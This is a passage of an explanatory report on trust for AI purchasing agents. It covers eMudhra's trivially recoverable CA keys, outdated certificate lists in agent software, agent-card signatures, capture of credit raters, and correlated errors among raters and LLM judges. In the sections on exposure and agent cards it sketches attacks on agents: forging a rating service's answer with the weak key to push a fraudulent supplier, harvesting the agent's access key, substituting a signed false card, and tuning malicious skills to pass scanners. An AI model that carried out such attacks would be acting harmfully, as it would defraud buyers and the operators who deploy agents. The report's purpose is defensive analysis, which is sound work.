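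Helme (2026) explains the weakness in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*. The private key is a number, *d*. The public key, which appears in the certificate, is *d* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed point on a curve. This multiplication means adding *d* copies of *G* using the curve's own rule for addition. Computing *d* × *G* is easy, but finding *d* from the result is impractical if *d* is chosen at random from about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities.

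All eight of eMudhra's numbers were below 256, and one was 4. To recover a key, Helme computed 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate. Recovering all eight keys took less than a second on a laptop. The certificates passed every ordinary check of their format, because 4 × *G* is a valid public key, so the only way to spot the problem was to try small numbers.

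According to Markovic, eMudhra blamed a faulty script in its key generation ceremony. The script created a second, weaker set of keys labelled similarly to the proper ones. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports that two independent audits missed the fault.

*How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno, 2026) describes how a volunteer nearly found the key. In November 2025, Hanno received a request to add small private numbers to badkeys, a free tool that Hanno develops for finding insecure keys. Hanno had already written a script to generate keys for numbers up to 16, and regularly ran badkeys on a public database of authorities' certificates. Adding the script's output to the tool's blocklist would have exposed the key with *d* = 4, but Hanno looked for a more elegant method that would cover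 more numbers, and other work took priority. Nearly a year later, a researcher known as Wayne ran a similar check on the same database.

Wayne reported the keys to eMudhra and to Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla on 17 October. To prove the problem without publishing the keys, Wayne used each one to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". Jackson writes in Mozilla's public announcement, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, that the report arrived at 20:06 UTC and that by 22:59 Mozilla had blocked the certificates in Firefox through a central list that reaches users without an update or restart. Google blocked them in Chrome the same day. eMudhra revoked them on 18 October, Apple blocked them on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, the day Mozilla told the public.

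This response was fast, but the weakness was almost 18 months old by then. Helme points out that a stolen key is taken by a particular thief at a particular time, but anyone who looked could have found these keys from the day the certificates existed.

*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, reports that the logs contain no entries for these intermediates. Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari enforce the logs, so a forged certificate could not have worked in them without an entry. A forger could have logged a certificate to get the timestamps, but that would have left a public entry. So it is very unlikely that anyone used the weak keys against up-to-date versions of these browsers.

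No such record exists for programs that don't check the logs. Greig reports that eMudhra's chairman, V. Srinivasan, said the flaw had led to no compromises or breaches. But *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* says nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against other programs. The company probably couldn't know either, because an attacker could have made a certificate on their own computer and shown it only to the victim.

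### Whether agents use the software that was exposed

Most programs other than browsers had none of the browsers' protections. Helme lists curl, Python, Node.js, Go and Java among those that, by default, trust a list of authorities stored on the computer and don't check for revocation or check the transparency logs. eMudhra's revocation therefore had no effect on them, and they would accept a forged certificate for any site until they got a software update.

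Agents commonly run on this software. The official developer kits for one agent protocol, ACP, are for Python and TypeScript (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025, *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*), and MCP also has official kits in both languages. TypeScript programs outside a browser usually run on Node.js. MCP's Python kit makes web requests through a library called httpx, which by default gets its list of authorities from a package called certifi. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* lists certifi among the packages that needed a patch, along with Node.js, Go, several Rust libraries and curl's list of authorities. Nobody has published a count of exposed agents, but an agent built with these kits and their default settings would have been at risk.

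Suppose an attacker controls part of the network between such an agent and its rating service. The attacker answers in the service's place, presents a certificate signed with the key 4, and returns a score of 92 for a fraudulent supplier. The agent sees a correct name and a valid chain of signatures, and may also send the attacker the access key it uses to log in to the service. An up-to-date copy of Chrome would have protected an agent when it opened pages in the browser, but not when its own code made separate lookups.

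The certifi patch is dated 19 October, so an agent rebuilt with current packages since then should be safe. The risk is in software that nobody updates. Companies often package an agent with fixed versions of its libraries in a container, a self-contained bundle that runs the same way on any server. They also have to rebuild Go programs, because each contains its own copy of the certificate-checking code. Brian Fox, co-founder of the security firm Sonatype, told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of where such lists are. The weak intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040, so a forgotten container could keep trusting them for more than 13 years.

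Dropping eMudhra's root from the list may not be enough, because Sectigo issued a second set of certificates. A program that trusts Sectigo's root and can't block individual intermediates may still accept the weak keys. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* therefore provides separate test addresses for the two chains. A company can have its agent connect to these addresses with the same code it uses for real lookups, and both connections should fail.

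Agents could also adopt the two protections that worked in browsers. Their software could require proof that a certificate is in the transparency logs, so a forger would at least have to leave a public record. An agent uses only a few trust services, so it could also store their public keys in advance and reject any others, much as Chrome's built-in list exposed the DigiNotar forgery. If the service signs its answers with one of these keys, the agent can detect a forged answer even if the certificate looks valid.

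If a service loses its key or changes it without warning, every agent that stored the old key will refuse the real service at the same moment. Google removed a Chrome feature that let any website ask browsers to store its keys, partly because a site owner's mistake could lock out visitors. A service should therefore give agents the public half of a spare key in advance and keep the private half somewhere separate from the main key.

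### Unsigned agent cards

An agent card needs its own signature mainly when it comes from somebody other than the supplier. If the purchasing agent downloads the card directly from the supplier's domain, the secure connection already protects it from changes in transit. But a card from a registry, search service or cache may have passed through several intermediaries, and without a signature the agent can't tell whether one of them replaced the endpoint.

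Optional signatures can leave agents open to tampering. Louck and colleagues checked three agent protocols against a list of 14 vulnerabilities, testing software for ACP and CORAL and relying on published studies for A2A. ACP lets developers sign parts of a message but doesn't require it, and in the tests, agents without strict settings were open to tampering and data theft. CORAL's design checked messages better, but its public software failed to check properly who was connecting and what they were allowed to do. The researchers recommend combining CORAL's architecture with compulsory signatures on every message.

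ACP's developers announced in August 2025 that they were merging their work into A2A, so ACP's flaws matter less for new projects. Version 0.3 of A2A, released in July 2025, added a standard format for signing agent cards, and version 1.0 describes how to put a card into a fixed form, sign it and check the signature. Clients can use these signatures to detect a replaced endpoint. But signatures are still optional, so a client that rejects every unsigned card as a forgery would turn away honest providers.

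A signature also helps only if the agent knows whose key to expect. A signed card can include a web address for the public key. If the agent accepts a key from any address the card gives, an attacker can sign a false card, point to their own key, and pass the check. The agent should accept only keys from the provider's own domain or from a list it already trusts. Relying on the domain fails if the attacker has a forged certificate for it, because the attacker can then supply both the card and the key. The agent could detect the change by comparing the new key with one saved from an earlier purchase, but it has no saved key for a provider it has never dealt with.

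A registry can reduce these risks by refusing unsigned cards and recording each provider's first key. If a card later arrives with a different key, the registry can hold it until the provider confirms the change. Every agent that uses the registry would benefit, but an intruder in the registry could then approve a false key for all of them.

### Why a bad authority is hard to remove

Blocking the eight weak intermediates did little harm to honest websites, because the logs contained no certificates that depended on them. But Markovic reports eMudhra's estimate that removing the root that had signed the intermediates would mean replacing about 30,000 customer certificates.

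Mozilla removed the root from its shared list of authorities anyway, on 20 October. Firefox didn't need the removal because it had already blocked the intermediates, but many other programs copy Mozilla's list and can't block a single intermediate, so they had to trust everything under the root or nothing. Jackson warned that some servers would become unavailable to users of these programs until they moved to new certificates. Google also planned to remove the root from Chrome, and EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026) reports that some legitimate certificates would stop working in Chrome unless their owners replaced them.

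The effects on public services seem to have been much smaller than in the Netherlands in 2011. India's technology ministry called them brief and limited, according to EconoTimes. Mozilla's public record of the incident, *eMudhra*, links to complaints that two Indian government sites, including the registration site for small businesses, would not load securely. The record was still open on 10 November.

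On 22 October, two days after the announcement, eMudhra (2026) said its board had decided to leave the global market for website certificates. According to Greig, Srinivasan said this business brought in only 1% of the company's revenue and had become costly to run, and blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. The company promised to keep its revocation service running until every certificate had expired or been replaced. Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026), quoting InfoWorld, adds that eMudhra offered customers free replacements from Sectigo. Yash Kadakia of the security firm Security Brigade warned customers against moving to another eMudhra root, since they might then have to move twice.

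Browser makers could act within days partly because eMudhra was small. Symantec was much larger, and by Google's count its brands had issued more than 30% of valid website certificates in 2015. In early 2017 a researcher found improper Symantec certificates in the transparency logs, and Google concluded that the company had failed to supervise partners who issued certificates in its name. Google proposed in March 2017 to withdraw trust in stages, but Chrome didn't complete the last stage until October 2018. Mozilla postponed its last stage that month because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used the old certificates.

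Because of its size, Symantec got about a year and a half that DigiNotar and eMudhra didn't get. The delay was probably acceptable because the problem was poor supervision and most existing certificates were sound. It would have been very dangerous if Symantec's private keys had been as easy to guess as eMudhra's, because browser makers would have had to choose between leaving users open to forgery and breaking a large part of the web overnight.

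Browser makers have since found a gentler way to remove a careless authority. When Google withdrew trust in Entrust in 2024, Chrome kept accepting certificates issued before a cut-off date but rejected later ones. Existing customers could therefore keep using their certificates until they expired. Chrome takes the date from the transparency logs, because an authority could write a false date in the certificate. If an attacker has the authority's key, a program that doesn't check the logs will accept a forged certificate with an old date.

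An identity authority for agents could have the same problem as it grows. If it had registered 30% of all suppliers, agents that stopped trusting it would have to refuse all of those suppliers, including the honest ones. Agents could remove it in stages only if they could check when each registration took place. If a key leaked, they would have to refuse every registration under that key until the suppliers had registered elsewhere. A supplier could do this quickly only if its name, sales history and reviews didn't depend on the old authority.

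## Whether raters can be captured by those they rate

An agent can reach the real trust service and still get a bad answer if the people who run the service gain by pleasing the supplier it rates. The best-documented example is the credit rating agencies in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

### How risky debt earned the top rating

Banks pool thousands of home loans and sell the right to the repayments as mortgage-backed securities. They divide each pool into layers called tranches. The top tranche has first claim on the repayments, and the bottom ones absorb the first losses. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Congress set up, describes how bankers found buyers for the lower tranches, many of them rated BBB. They pooled these tranches into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided those into tranches too. Credit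 rating agencies rated most of each CDO triple-A, although it consisted mainly of tranches they had already rated much lower.

The bank that arranged a CDO chose and paid the agencies that rated it. As Griffin and Tang explain in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009), a bank that couldn't agree with one agency could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another. Banks also had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely rating before asking for it. They could adjust a deal until it passed, much as an attacker can adjust a malicious skill until a scanner clears it.

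Eric Kolchinsky ran the unit at Moody's that rated CDOs backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. According to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, Kolchinsky told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he refused only one questionable deal in that job. The banker went to another agency and still got the two triple-A ratings he wanted.

Shopping of this kind inflates ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 10% chance of mistakenly giving a bad deal the top rating, independently of the others. If somebody else picks two agencies for the bank, the chance that the deal gets two top ratings is 1%. If the bank can ask all three and use the two highest ratings, the chance is 2.8%. If it needs only one top rating, the chance is 27%.

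Many investors had to use credit ratings whether they believed them or not. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that many pension and money market funds could hold only bonds above a certain grade, and that insurers' capital requirements depended on the ratings of their investments. A high rating was therefore worth paying for simply because it allowed these institutions to buy the bond.

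Ownership may have added to the pressure. Moody's became a separate public company in 2000, and its senior managers began to be paid partly in its stock. Mark Froeba, a former senior vice president, testified that analysts' fear shifted from getting a rating wrong to losing market share. Froeba also said that bankers could have a difficult analyst kept off their deals or appeal over the analysts' heads to managers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three largest agencies' combined revenues rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products like these.

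In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities, more than 30 every working day. They were worth $869 billion. Phil Angelides, who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, said 83% of them later lost that rating.

### How a threshold makes everyone sell at once

A downgrade does more damage when many investors use the same cut-off. Bonds rated BBB− or higher count as investment grade, and those rated BB+, the next grade down, or lower count as junk. A downgrade from BBB− to BB+ may reflect only a small change in the agency's view of the risk. But suppose 200 funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and each owns $5 million of one company's debt. When the rating falls to BB+, the funds must together sell $1 billion of bonds at once. Buyers know the funds have no choice, so they can demand a low price. The company then has to pay more to borrow,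 which makes it more likely to default.

On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs. A Senate inquiry later found that the rating agencies' mass downgrades had triggered sales of securities that were no longer investment grade.

The rule for combining ratings also affects which agencies issuers hire. Until July 2005, a widely used Lehman Brothers bond index classified each bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings, so a bond that only one of them rated investment grade counted as junk. The index then switched to the middle of three ratings, adding Fitch's. A favourable Fitch rating could now move such a bond into investment grade, which gave its issuer a good reason to pay for one.

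Agents can create the same problem without any regulation. If 10,000 agents run software that rejects suppliers with scores below 90, a supplier that slips from 90 to 89 loses all their orders at once, so it would pay a lot for one more point. If the software instead gradually lowered its spending cap for a supplier as the score fell, each point would be worth less, and the supplier would have less reason to seek a favour from the rater.

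### Whether payment and competition changed the ratings

Honest forecasts can fail too, so the later downgrades don't prove that anyone gave in to pressure. Griffin and Tang therefore examined how one of the three big agencies departed from its own model. For each of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, they compared the share that the model would have allowed at triple-A with the share that the agency actually rated triple-A. The model's results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation they built themselves, but only 0.49 with the actual ratings.

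The agency's adjustments were upward in 84% of cases, and on average they added 12.1 percentage points to the triple-A share. They were largest for the deals that the model liked least:

| CDOs, by the triple-A share the model allowed | Model's share | Average adjustment | Share actually rated triple-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | About 85% | About zero | 85.3% |

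Expert judgement can improve on a model, so an adjustment isn't necessarily suspicious. But the managers' experience and extra protections such as insurance didn't explain these adjustments, and the CDOs with larger ones were later downgraded more severely. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, more than 90% of the triple-A tranches met only the agency's own standard for AA. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the triple-A tranches would have averaged BBB. The data don't show why the agency departed from them.

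S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974 provides a better test of whether the source of payment affects ratings. Moody's had made the same switch in 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, the gap closed. A general change in the economy can't explain this, because it would have affected both agencies' ratings of a bond.

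S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, but only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. The average increase saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. But higher ratings aren't always less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the change, the agencies that issuers paid became better and faster at predicting default, relative to those that investors paid. Issuers may also have given the agencies they hired more information. A fifth of a category is small compared with the gap between AAA and BBB, and issuers had been paying for ratings for three decades before the crisis, so payment alone probably didn't cause the failure.

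Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P became more lenient when Fitch, long a much smaller agency, began to compete seriously with them. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where its share rose more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely linked to the interest rates investors demanded. This is evidence against relying on competition to keep a dominant scoring service honest, as supporters of an open rating ledger do.

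The ratings also became worse at separating safe companies from risky ones. In one set of estimates, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, so something else might have caused both its growth and the weaker ratings. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's share wasn't related to growth in an industry's borrowing or to its profits. They also found that accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so Fitch hadn't just moved into industries where default was hard to predict. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) later examined whether the link is causal. The effect may also depend on the competitor. For ratings of governments,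 *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after the smaller agency DBRS did.

Competition can make a rater more lenient by reducing the value of its reputation. Suppose a lenient rating earns the rater an extra *b* today, but with probability *q* it is exposed and the rater loses future business worth *V*. Leniency pays when *b* > *qV*. If *b* is $100,000, *q* is 10% and *V* is $2 million, the expected loss is $200,000, and the rater does better by being strict. If a new competitor reduces *V* to $800,000, the expected loss falls to $80,000, and leniency pays. Becker and Milbourn suggest a mechanism of this sort, and name rating shopping as another possibility. They also note that defaults are rare and may come years later, which keeps *q* low.

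Agencies may also match each other's leniency. According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Moody's and S&P often disagreed about the risks in a CDO but typically rated the same share of it triple-A. Triple-A tranches rated by both were more likely to default than those rated by only one. A second rating may therefore add little if both raters want the same customer.

### Whether the models were simply wrong

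At the commission's hearing, the head of Moody's and Warren Buffett, who ran its largest shareholder, gave a different explanation, saying that hardly anyone had expected house prices to fall so far. *The CDO Machine* argues that this mistake was so expensive because the agencies had assumed that if one mortgage-backed security failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

A pool of 100 securities, each with a 5% chance of failing, will have 5 failures on average, whether or not the failures are correlated. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 2, so a tranche that loses money only after 20 failures is almost perfectly safe. If the correlation between any two failures is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 12, and more than 20 failures become quite possible. When house prices fell across the country, securities that were supposed to spread the risk failed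 together.

This explanation is at least partly right. An honest agency with the same model would also have overrated these deals. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS lost heavily on top-rated tranches they had kept, which suggests they believed the ratings.

But a wrong model doesn't explain why the agency Griffin and Tang studied kept departing from its model in the issuers' favour. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a later comparison by Griffin and Tang of two teams at one agency. The team that monitored CDOs after their sale judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency could evidently have rated CDOs more accurately with its existing staff.

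The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank that defends having issuers pay for ratings, points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. The agencies had ranked the securities in roughly the right order, which helps an investor compare two bonds. But a fund that may buy anything rated triple-A depends on the standard for that rating, which the agencies had set far too low.

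The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put part of the blame for the crisis on firms and investors who "blindly relied" on credit rating agencies. It did not accept that "computer models gone haywire" had caused it. An agent that buys from any supplier with a score above 90 would be relying on ratings in much the same way.

### What happened when auditors no longer depended on their clients

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The regulator could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors can't have taken them all.

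The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers picked at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
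4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. The factories also polluted less, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate reports. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system had led auditors to misreport even though they could be truthful under other rules.

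The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, and they probably depended on one another. Auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants could choose them, even with repeat checks, and an assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. In the earlier inequality, random assignment and fixed pay reduced *b*, and the repeat checks raised *q*.

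These checks were possible because pollution is easy to measure again. Half of them took place within ten days of the audit. Nobody can check that soon whether a borrower will repay a loan in 2035 or a supplier will still be honest next year. The method should therefore suit identity checks, uptime measurements and scans of fixed files better than forecasts of conduct.

Duflo and colleagues also found that many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. An outsider could look for a similar pattern in agent ratings. If hundreds of suppliers score 90 or 91 and hardly any score 88 or 89, the rater may be helping them over a threshold of 90. The suppliers may instead have improved just enough to pass, so the pattern is a reason to repeat the evaluations but doesn't prove capture.

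### What the reforms of credit ratings achieved

Credit ratings never got a reform like the one in Gujarat. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their work up front, which weakened the incentive to please banks because an agency would earn something even if the bank disliked its opinion and went elsewhere. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate securities such as CDOs, but the final Dodd-Frank Act required only a study of the idea, and issuers still choose their raters.

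Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act addressed compulsory use of credit ratings by requiring federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness. Federal bank regulators, for example, now require a bank to judge for itself whether a borrower can repay, though it may still consider ratings. The law didn't apply to state insurance rules, and funds, lenders and index providers could still keep rating thresholds in their contracts.

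Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank Act had done little to change the conflict of interest that arises when issuers pay for their own ratings. A Senate panel wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to rank the rating agencies by accuracy. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than payment by issuers did. If so, section 939A of the act, which required federal regulators to remove that reliance from their rules, addressed the larger problem, but only where federal rules applied.

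Supervision seems to have helped too. The study of government ratings found that stronger regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share. Even so, *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes continuing criticism that neither the fear of penalties nor the fear of a damaged reputation offsets the incentives created by issuers' fees.

Payment by investors also biases ratings, because an investor who already owns a bond wants its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

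Privately commissioned ratings are harder to assess because only the borrower and selected investors see them. Outsiders can't easily compare them with later defaults, the way Becker and Milbourn did with published ratings, so inflated ratings could last longer before anyone proved they were inflated. US life insurers use private ratings for many private loans, and they have a reason to prefer generous ones because state insurance rules still tie capital requirements to ratings.

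### Who pays, chooses and owns the raters of agents

Nobody appears to have documented an agent trust service raising a score or clearing a tool to please a provider. But these services are new, little money depends on most of their verdicts, and outsiders couldn't easily spot a favour inside a private formula. The incentives are easier to examine than the conduct:

| Service | Who pays or chooses | Possible source of bias |
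|---|---|---|
| ANS registration | The provider chooses where to register and pays for its domain | A company that sells domains gains when more agents register |
| ERC-8004 validation | The agent's owner chooses the validator | Lenient validators may get more requests |
| Scans on skills.sh and ClawHub | The marketplace chooses the scanners | A marketplace benefits from a large catalogue |
| Website certificates | The site's owner chooses the authority and pays any fee | An authority gains by making its checks quick and easy |
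| AgentValve trust roots | The new seller pays a fixed fee | Whoever sets up the system chooses the roots |

ERC-8004's design for validation is the closest to credit ratings before 2008. Suppose 20 honest validators each have an independent 10% chance of passing a bad piece of work. An owner who can ask all of them and show buyers only the best result has an 88% chance of getting at least one pass. Buyers could protect themselves by choosing the validator themselves or by counting every request the owner made. Requests on a public ledger are easy to count, but an owner could get private opinions first and publish only the request it expects to succeed.

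Skill authors can't choose their scanners on a marketplace, which is an advantage over the old rating system. They can still choose the marketplace, and a strict one may lose authors to its competitors. Skills.sh shows three outside scanners' reports side by side, so its owner, Vercel, would struggle to hide an unfavourable report without removing that scanner. Raters can also be biased towards overstating danger. The security firm AIR had its own marketplace to promote, and companies that sell scanners benefit when skills look dangerous.

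GoDaddy sells domain names and runs an ANS registry. Under its design document, providers could raise their trust scores by paying for stronger certificates. Those certificates involve more checks, which partly justifies the higher scores, but a rich provider could buy a better position in search results without behaving any better.

Letting customers pay the rater can work when somebody else supervises, as website certificates show. Certificate authorities compete for site owners' business, but browser makers don't need fees from the authorities and can remove a careless authority's root, as Mozilla did with eMudhra's. One gap in this supervision is that authorities hire their own auditors. Two audits missed eMudhra's weak keys, though that may have been an ordinary oversight, and nothing suggests that the fees influenced the auditors.

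A registry could copy the Gujarat system fairly cheaply. If an evaluation costs $50 and a second evaluator repeats one in five, the average cost is $60 per provider. The registry would collect this amount from every provider, assign evaluators at random and pay more to those whose results the second evaluator confirms. But whoever runs the pool could steer easy cases to friendly evaluators, so the registry should publish the random draw in a form outsiders can check.

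A rating service could prove that it had applied its published formula to a supplier without exception, using cryptographic proofs like those proposed for ERC-8004 validation, which Allen and colleagues also discuss. Such a proof would have exposed the adjustments that Griffin and Tang had to reconstruct years later. It wouldn't show that the formula was good or that the reviews were genuine, and a captured service could write the favour into the formula itself.

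### Default settings and appeals

A default setting can compel the use of a rating almost as effectively as a law. An author who wants to reach ClawHub's users, for example, has to satisfy its scanners. If a popular software kit comes with one rating service and a cut-off of 90, most companies will probably leave both as they are. The service then keeps its customers even if its ratings get worse, which removes the main penalty for leniency. Kits could reduce this risk by making companies choose a service during installation and letting them switch later without rebuilding the agent.

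Honest providers also need a way to challenge false alarms, like the one the Scientific Agent Skills library offers. Mozilla discusses complaints about certificate authorities in public. But if a large customer of a rating company can call a senior manager and get an analyst overruled, as Froeba said of Moody's, the appeal becomes a way to capture the rater. A safer system would send the case to an evaluator who doesn't know how much the provider pays, and publish the reasons for any change to the rating.

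Buyers and competitors should be able to appeal a provider's rating too. Suppose a service wrongly fails 50 providers and wrongly passes another 50. If only providers can appeal, only the first 50 will do so. Even if the service decides every appeal correctly, all the remaining errors will be in the providers' favour. Some competitors would file baseless complaints, so the service could require evidence that a second evaluator can check, such as a failed delivery or a file that behaves differently from its description.

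## Whether several services fail independently

An agent can consult several trust services instead of one. If one service is offline, another may answer, and if one has a bug, reads false reviews or has taken a bribe, the others may outvote it. An attacker would also have to fool several services at once. But these benefits depend on the services failing separately, because a second service can't correct the first if it makes the same mistake.

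### How a common cause limits a vote

Suppose three raters each give the wrong verdict on 5% of providers, and the purchasing agent follows the majority. The majority is wrong when at least two raters err. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, which is roughly one-seventh of a single rater's error rate.

Now suppose a fifth of each rater's errors have a common cause, such as a false company record that all three consult. This makes all three wrong on 1% of providers. On the other 99%, each rater errs independently about 4% of the time, and the majority errs about 0.5% of the time. The majority's overall error rate is about 1.5%, twice the figure for independent raters.

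If the common cause has probability *c*, and the raters' separate mistakes mislead the majority with probability *m*, the vote is wrong with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*. More raters reduce *m* but leave *c* unchanged:

| Raters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, a fifth of errors from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
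| 9 | 0.003% | 1.00% |

With the common cause, going from three raters to nine triples the fees but lowers the error rate by only half a percentage point. Adding more raters cannot bring the error rate below 1%.

Raters can also fail together without sharing any data or software, because some swindlers are harder to spot than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software. Suppose 90% of swindlers are crude and each rater misses 1% of them, while 10% are skilled and each rater misses 41% of those. Each rater then misses 5% overall. If the raters failed independently, two of them would both miss a swindler 0.25% of the time. They actually both miss one 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%, of the time. A majority of three raters misses 3.7%, only a little better than one rater's 5%. If each rater missed more than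 half of the skilled swindlers, adding raters would make the majority miss even more of them.

### Programs that failed together

Since the 1970s, some engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

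The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If failures had been independent, these individual failure rates would have led two or more programs to fail on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. One from Virginia and one from California both failed on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected by chance.

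About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be hard for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately.

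*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Using five coding tools, 23 models each wrote the program from the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these 48 were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed, but two or more programs failed together 429 times. If they had failed independently, about 115 such failures would be expected.

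The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. An especially common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the tools.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, averaged over all 17,296 possible groups. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and its partners outvoted it almost every time. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved on them much less. In the worst groups, at least two members shared a mistake, and the vote failed 419 times. Like the 1% in the table, those failures would remain if the group gained more programs with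 the same mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit on a wider range of tasks. In the study, 12 language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Giving the models different instructions made almost no difference. Three rating services that use the same model with different prompts may therefore be little more reliable together than one alone.

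### Mistakes that language models share

Raters increasingly use language models to judge skills, agent cards and other text, so if their models make the same errors, the raters can too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

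The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuited to the job. But most other raters could also reject an honest supplier that one model misjudges.

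Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed such overlap as an effective number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth

*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

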